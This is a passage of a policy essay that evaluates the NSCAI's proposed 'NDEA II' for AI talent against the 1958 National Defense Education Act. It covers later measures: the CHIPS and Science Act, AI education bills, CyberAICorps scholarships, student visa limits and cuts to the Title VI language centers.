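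But the 1958 fellowships were limited to new or expanded doctoral programs, so they paid for places to study as well as for students. NDEA II has no such requirement. A fellow could use the money at a department that was already full of good students and then join a technology company. In the same draft, the NSCAI complained that the center of AI research had moved from universities to the private sector. The 1958 design would have been more useful for addressing that problem.

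For undergraduates, NDEA II most resembles the scholarships that Congress cut from the 1958 bill. Segal mistakenly lists scholarships among the ways the Eisenhower program broadened the talent pool. The NSCAI did not discuss the choice between scholarships and loans. Loans let the government help more students with the same money, because borrowers pay most of it back and colleges can lend it again, but scholarships are better at attracting students who are afraid of debt.

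### The historical claims

The NSCAI wrote that the NDEA authorized more than $1 billion toward "decreasing student loans" and other purposes. But the Act expanded student lending. It started a national loan program and authorized more for it each year, from $47.5 million in fiscal 1959 to $90 million in 1962, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The commissioners may have been thinking of the low interest rate or the loan forgiveness for teachers, both of which reduced what borrowers owed. The phrase also appears in the January draft, so it was not a last-minute error.

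They then wrote that many students could attend college because of the Act, and gave the enrollment totals for 1960 and 1970. A reader would naturally conclude that the NDEA had doubled enrollment, though they did not quite say so. The loans can explain only a small part of the rise. Apart from the law itself, the only source in the endnotes for this passage is the Senate history page that Time.Graphics reproduces. McKenzie (2024) repeats the figures in *Science Leaders Prepare Pitch for National Defense Education Act 2.0* and also implies that the Act caused the rise.

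The statement that the Act "helped America win the Space Race" has no endnote. It could be true, since an engineering student who took out a loan in 1959 could have graduated by 1963 and worked on Apollo for six years before the first Moon landing. But nobody has shown how many Apollo engineers received NDEA money or would have chosen another career without it. Apollo cost more than $20 billion, and the jobs it created were a strong reason to study engineering, while the Act rewarded borrowers for becoming schoolteachers.

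In the draft, the NSCAI also credited the Act with helping to power the microelectronics industry and playing an important role in winning the Cold War. The Cold War claim is too broad to test. Jack Kilby demonstrated the first integrated circuit in September 1958, the month Eisenhower signed the law, so any contribution to microelectronics came later, through the engineers the growing industry hired.

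The blueprint also claims, without an endnote, that the NDEA increased the number of mathematics and science teachers. Loan forgiveness makes this plausible, although history teachers received the same benefit. Another claim without an endnote is that the Act focused on "defense-centric fields", particularly on a shortage of mathematicians. The Act did fund mathematics equipment, but Congress restricted only the vocational program to defense fields.

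### The case for the analogy

These errors weaken the NSCAI's history more than its proposal. American universities awarded about three times as many science and engineering doctorates in 1970 as in the late 1950s. The NDEA was one of several federal programs that contributed to that growth, and historians who doubt its effect on schools agree that it strengthened universities. If AI research needs more people with doctorates, the NDEA's graduate fellowships are a reasonable place to look for a model.

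The NSCAI also wrote that the race for AI "is not like the space race to the moon." This fits poorly with its use of Sputnik, but it could support the case for a new education act. The Moon race would end once someone landed, so a law that took ten years to produce results risked being too late. A long competition over a technology with many uses gives slow investments more time to produce results.

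Mignon Clyburn, one of the commissioners, argued differently in The Hill's *Now is the time for a new National Defense Education Act*, presenting NDEA II as a way to correct unequal access to good schooling. She wrote that women, minorities and people with low incomes leave STEM fields at higher rates than others. Minorities held 33 percent of STEM jobs and 37 percent of all jobs between 2017 and 2019. The gap is wider for women, who Segal says make up 28 percent of the science and engineering workforce and 47 percent of the whole workforce. On Clyburn's view, the country loses able people it could train at home.

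The history supports this argument better than it supports the claim about the Space Race. The NDEA's loans went to needy students of both sexes, and the small comparison of minority applicants for NSF fellowships suggested that an award matters more to people with fewer alternatives.

Yet the blueprint has no income test for the scholarships, which make up most of the $7.2 billion. If the NSF chose recipients by grades and test scores, many of them would have studied engineering anyway. The undergraduate stipends alone would cost $1 billion a year. The same money would give 100,000 low-income students $10,000 each, four times as many people as the NSCAI proposed to help.

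## What has been enacted and proposed since 2021

Congress and federal agencies have taken up parts of the NSCAI's plan separately, through a science law, a scholarship program and several narrower bills. Supporters of a new NDEA were still preparing their proposal in October 2024, more than three years after the NSCAI's report. Since then the government has tightened the rules for foreign students and twice withdrawn money from the foreign language centers that the 1958 Act created.

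### The campaign for "NDEA 2.0"

The National Science Board, which oversees the NSF, led the new campaign. Its chair in 2024 was Darío Gil, then director of research at IBM. According to McKenzie, Gil told a National Academies meeting that October that the country needed a "big, bold legislative response" to its shortage of scientists and engineers. The campaigners planned to present a proposal to the incoming administration in December. They wanted $20 billion over five years to support students in critical fields such as AI, relieve the shortage of STEM teachers, and build up local education and training.

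Gil said the $20 billion reflected the size of the original NDEA, adjusted for inflation, and an estimate of present needs. Inflation accounts for only about half of that amount, since $1 billion in 1958 was worth about $11 billion in 2024. As a share of the economy, the request was twice the NSCAI's but less than a third of the original NDEA's.

| | Total | Average yearly share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
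| 1958 Act, as authorized | About $1 billion over four years | 0.048 percent |
| NDEA II (2021) | $8.2 billion over five years | 0.007 percent |
| NDEA 2.0 (2024) | $20 billion over five years | 0.014 percent |

Gil had not settled how to divide the money and wanted government, industry and philanthropy to decide together. Companies know which skills they are short of, so their advice could keep colleges from training people for jobs that don't exist. But companies also have a reason to ask the public to pay for training they would otherwise provide themselves.

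People at the meeting worried about how to secure funding and how to promote diversity in STEM when several states had passed laws against diversity programs. They suggested asking states to match federal funds, as the 1958 Act did for school laboratories, and stressing competition with China. Hill and Elliott had also looked for a justification that opponents would find hard to attack. Gil has since joined the Trump administration as the Energy Department's under secretary for science.

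Other writers have made the Sputnik comparison without asking for an education law. *China's Sputnik moment* (Siskind, 2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, calls an AI model trained in China today's equivalent of the satellite and discusses President Trump's plan for an "AI talent reserve".

### Science funding and AI education

The largest education program to become law after the NSCAI's report was in the CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022. The act is best known for subsidizing semiconductor factories, but it also authorized about $81 billion for the NSF over five years, including about $13 billion for STEM education. Congress then appropriated much less. In fiscal 2024, the NSF's education directorate received about $1.2 billion of the roughly $2.5 billion authorized, and the NSF as a whole received $9.1 billion of the $15.6 billion authorized.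 People at the 2024 meeting cited this shortfall as a warning for NDEA 2.0, which would also depend on yearly appropriations.

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14277 on AI education. It set up a White House task force and directed agencies to prioritize AI in their existing grants for teacher training and other programs. An executive order cannot appropriate money, so agencies had to fund any new emphasis on AI with money Congress had already provided.

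Congress has considered bills that would go further. In September 2025, Representative Vince Fong, a California Republican, introduced the *NSF AI Education Act of 2025* with two Democrats. It would support AI education and professional development through the NSF. A Senate bill of the same name followed on March 2, 2026. In June, the House science committee unanimously approved Fong's bill, according to *Fong AI Education Bill Passes Committee* (2026), from his office.

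The same committee approved the LIFT AI Act. The bill would authorize the NSF to support teaching materials, teacher training and classroom tools that help pupils understand AI, according to House Science Committee Republicans in *H.R. 5584, LIFT AI Act* (2026). Google and a technology industry association endorsed it. The bill resembles the NSF's curriculum projects of the Sputnik years more than the NDEA, which paid for laboratories but did not try to change the teaching in them.

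A longer AI bill, in an April 2026 text from Rep. Lieu's office, includes AI centers at community colleges and a National STEM Teacher Corps. The colleges would reach students whom an elite scholarship competition would probably miss. The teacher corps is closer to the 1958 Act, which rewarded borrowers for becoming teachers.

The defense authorization bill for fiscal 2026 included a section on defense AI institutes, according to AAU's *NDAA 2026 Provisions of Note*, a summary for research universities. Universities would host the institutes, which could work on basic AI science. Senators Ted Cruz and John Cornyn had proposed such an institute. A press release from Cruz's office, *Cruz, Cornyn Introduce Legislation to Advance Defense Innovation and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that it would help the country keep its advantage over foreign adversaries. The release also cited Trump's 2025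 AI Action Plan, which called for turning the senior military colleges into centers of AI research and training.

Institutes could address a weakness in NDEA II, which paid students generously but did not require universities to add places for them. A department can train more people if an institute hires professors and buys computing time, but an institute that mainly gives contracts to established research groups may increase research output without adding many researchers.

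### Scholarships in exchange for service

The NSF's CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service is the current program most like the scholarships the NSCAI proposed. It grew out of CyberCorps, which paid for students' cybersecurity training if they agreed to work for the government afterward. The NSF runs it with the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Homeland Security, under one statute on cybersecurity and another on AI. The AI statute was part of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and the first awards came nearly four years after the act became law.

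NSF announced those awards on July 28, 2026. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that the first awards went to 14 colleges and universities. Students learn to use AI to detect and investigate cyberattacks, and to build AI systems that can withstand them. Graduates must work on AI or cybersecurity in a government organization for at least as long as they held the scholarship.

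The program is small. UT Dallas' *CyberCorps(R) Scholarship for Service (SFS)*, a notice to the university's faculty, gives a limit of 25 projects a year. A college can receive up to $2.5 million for scholarships or $500,000 to develop new courses and methods. If the NSF made 25 awards at the higher limit, they would total $62.5 million a year, about 4 percent of the $1.44 billion a year that the NSCAI estimated for its scholarships, fellowships and postdoctoral posts.

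The service requirement reduces selection effects, because the government gets several years of work even from students who would have finished a computing degree anyway. To measure the program's effect, an evaluator would need to estimate how many recipients would have taken a government job without it, which is easier than determining whether a fellowship made someone a scientist. The requirement also addresses Senator McCain's complaint about defense fellows who owed no service.

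The scholarship's weakness is that it depends on someone in government hiring the graduates. If they don't complete their service, the scholarship becomes a loan. President Trump froze most federal civilian hiring in January 2025, and a similar freeze could leave graduates in debt through no fault of their own. The 1958 Act had gentler terms. Its borrowers all knew from the start that they had a loan, and those who taught had part of it canceled.

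### The immigration half

Part of the NSCAI's immigration plan came close to passing in 2022. In February the House approved the America COMPETES Act, which would have exempted foreigners with advanced STEM degrees from the yearly green card limits and created a visa for company founders. That summer the House and Senate reduced their competing bills to the CHIPS and Science Act and left out the immigration provisions. The funding for factories and research programs had enough support from both parties to pass without them.

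Policy has since moved in the opposite direction. In September 2025, President Trump ordered a $100,000 payment for new H-1B petitions, which employers use to bring in skilled foreign workers. The Department of Homeland Security later issued a rule limiting foreign students' stays to four years unless they obtain an extension. The rule was due to take effect on September 15, 2026, according to Mistick in *Washington Update*, a newsletter from the National Association of Independent Colleges and Universities.

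A limit of four years is about right for a bachelor's degree but too short for most doctorates. The defense fellows whom Belanich and colleagues traced took an average of 5.6 years, even though they were excellent students with secure funding. Under such a rule, a typical foreign doctoral student would have to apply for an extension in the middle of a dissertation. The NSCAI had wanted to give such students green cards when they finished their doctorates.

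NDEA II would have been too small to offset a large loss of foreign students, since it would have supported only about a tenth as many new people a year as the proposed green cards for STEM doctorates. If a tenth of those foreign graduates studied or worked elsewhere, the loss would equal a full year's intake of fellows, even if no fellow would have earned a doctorate otherwise.

### The language centers

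The best-known surviving part of the 1958 Act is its support for foreign languages and area studies. NAICU's *International Education* traces these programs from the NDEA to Title VI of the Higher Education Act. Congress let the NDEA's loan program, by then called Perkins Loans, lapse in 2017.

In September 2025 the U.S. Department of Education told the Title VI grantees that it would not continue their grants, writing that the programs "do not advance American interests or values." The programs included university centers, fellowships for language students and international business programs. The department moved their combined $86 million for fiscal 2025 to other uses, including a one-time investment in historically Black colleges, according to NAICU's *Funding for International Education Terminated*.

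Congress nevertheless appropriated $80.6 million for international education in fiscal 2026, according to *White House Tries to Cancel Millions for International Ed Programs* (Knott, 2026). The 1958 Act had authorized about $15 million a year for languages, or about $170 million in today's prices, though that sum included institutes for schoolteachers. In February 2026 the administration arranged to move the Title VI programs to the State Department. It then merged those based in the United States into a single competition, which opened on June 12. Colleges had 25 days to apply for about 50 grants, according to *How Trump's Pocket Rescissions Could Affect Higher Ed* (Blake, 2026).

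On September 25, 2026, President Trump asked Congress to cancel $810 million in spending, including about $70 million for international education. Under a 1974 law, the president can withhold money for 45 days while Congress considers such a request. But the fiscal year ended on September 30, so the money would expire before the 45 days ended. Critics call this a pocket rescission. NAICU says the administration had already awarded the new grants to colleges, but language advocates at JNCL warned in an appeal, *White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to rescind $810 million*, that applicants might receive none. Both could be right if officials had chosen the winners but not yet committed the money.

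Four days later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded in a letter to congressional leaders titled *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* that the president could not withhold the money past the end of the fiscal year. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, also called the cancellation unlawful.

The administration had used the same method in 2025 to cancel more than $4 billion in foreign aid. Roll Call's *White House cancels health, education funds approved by Congress* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court upheld the administration's right to do this. Executive Watch's *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services* (2026) reports instead that the Court let the cancellation stand because the plaintiffs probably could not sue, and that it did not decide whether the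 method was legal. The second account fits the Court's 2025 order, which dealt with an emergency request and was not a final judgment. Still, colleges may have no way to recover the money even if the GAO is right.

A short-term funding law runs until December 11, 2026, and Congress put off decisions on the rest of fiscal 2027 until after the midterm elections, according to APLU's *Stopgap Funding Measure with Short-Term Block of Uniform Guidance* (2026). Even if Congress restores the grants, the centers will have gone through two years of disruption, and a university can't easily rehire an Urdu teacher who has left for another job.

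Supporters of the centers still cite national security. Fanta Aw, head of NAFSA, an association of international educators, told Blake that the programs had trained speakers of Urdu and Farsi when intelligence agencies needed them after the attacks of September 11, 2001. NAFSA's members benefit from the grants, but the example fits the purpose Congress had in 1958. The White House objected to particular projects, including dissertations on queer and transgender communities abroad, but did not dispute the need for languages. Although the national security argument helped get the NDEA through Congress, it has not protected the language centers from disputes over what scholars study.

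### Whether talent is still scarce

The NSCAI's main evidence of a shortage was the gap between open computing jobs and new computer science graduates. That comparison was weak in 2021 and is weaker now. AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, so one programmer can do work that used to take several. Cheaper software could lead companies to order more of it and hire more people, but young workers have not benefited so far. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, an August 2026 paper by the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers.

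They did not find widespread displacement of workers, and the 19 percent is a gap between groups, not a count of jobs lost to AI. The most exposed jobs also include work outside computing. Still, these are the ages at which people leave college and look for a first job. A student who entered college in 2022 on an NDEA II scholarship would have graduated into this market in 2026. The 25,000 undergraduate scholarships, which made up most of the NSCAI's estimated cost, now look like the hardest part of the plan to justify as a remedy for a shortage.

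The case is stronger for advanced researchers. In 2025 Meta offered a few AI researchers pay packages reportedly worth more than $100 million, which shows that exceptional researchers are scarce. The offers are weaker evidence about the thousands of ordinary PhD graduates a fellowship program would produce. Someone who starts a doctorate in 2027 will probably finish in 2032 or 2033, and nobody knows how many people AI research will need by then.

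The Learning Policy Institute, an education research group, counted more than 400,000 teaching posts in 2025 that were vacant or held by people without full certification, about one in eight nationwide. Mathematics and science posts are among the hardest to fill. A weak job market for young programmers might lead some to consider teaching, but schools would have to compete with other employers that want people who are good at mathematics.

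Government agencies have trouble competing with private employers for computer scientists. About half of the defense fellows in computer science in the 2000s went to companies whose work had no direct connection to government needs. A lack of training did not keep them out of government, since they had finished their studies with public money. Recruiting may be easier while private companies hire fewer beginners, but agencies would still need to offer enough pay and interesting work to keep experienced specialists after their service ends.
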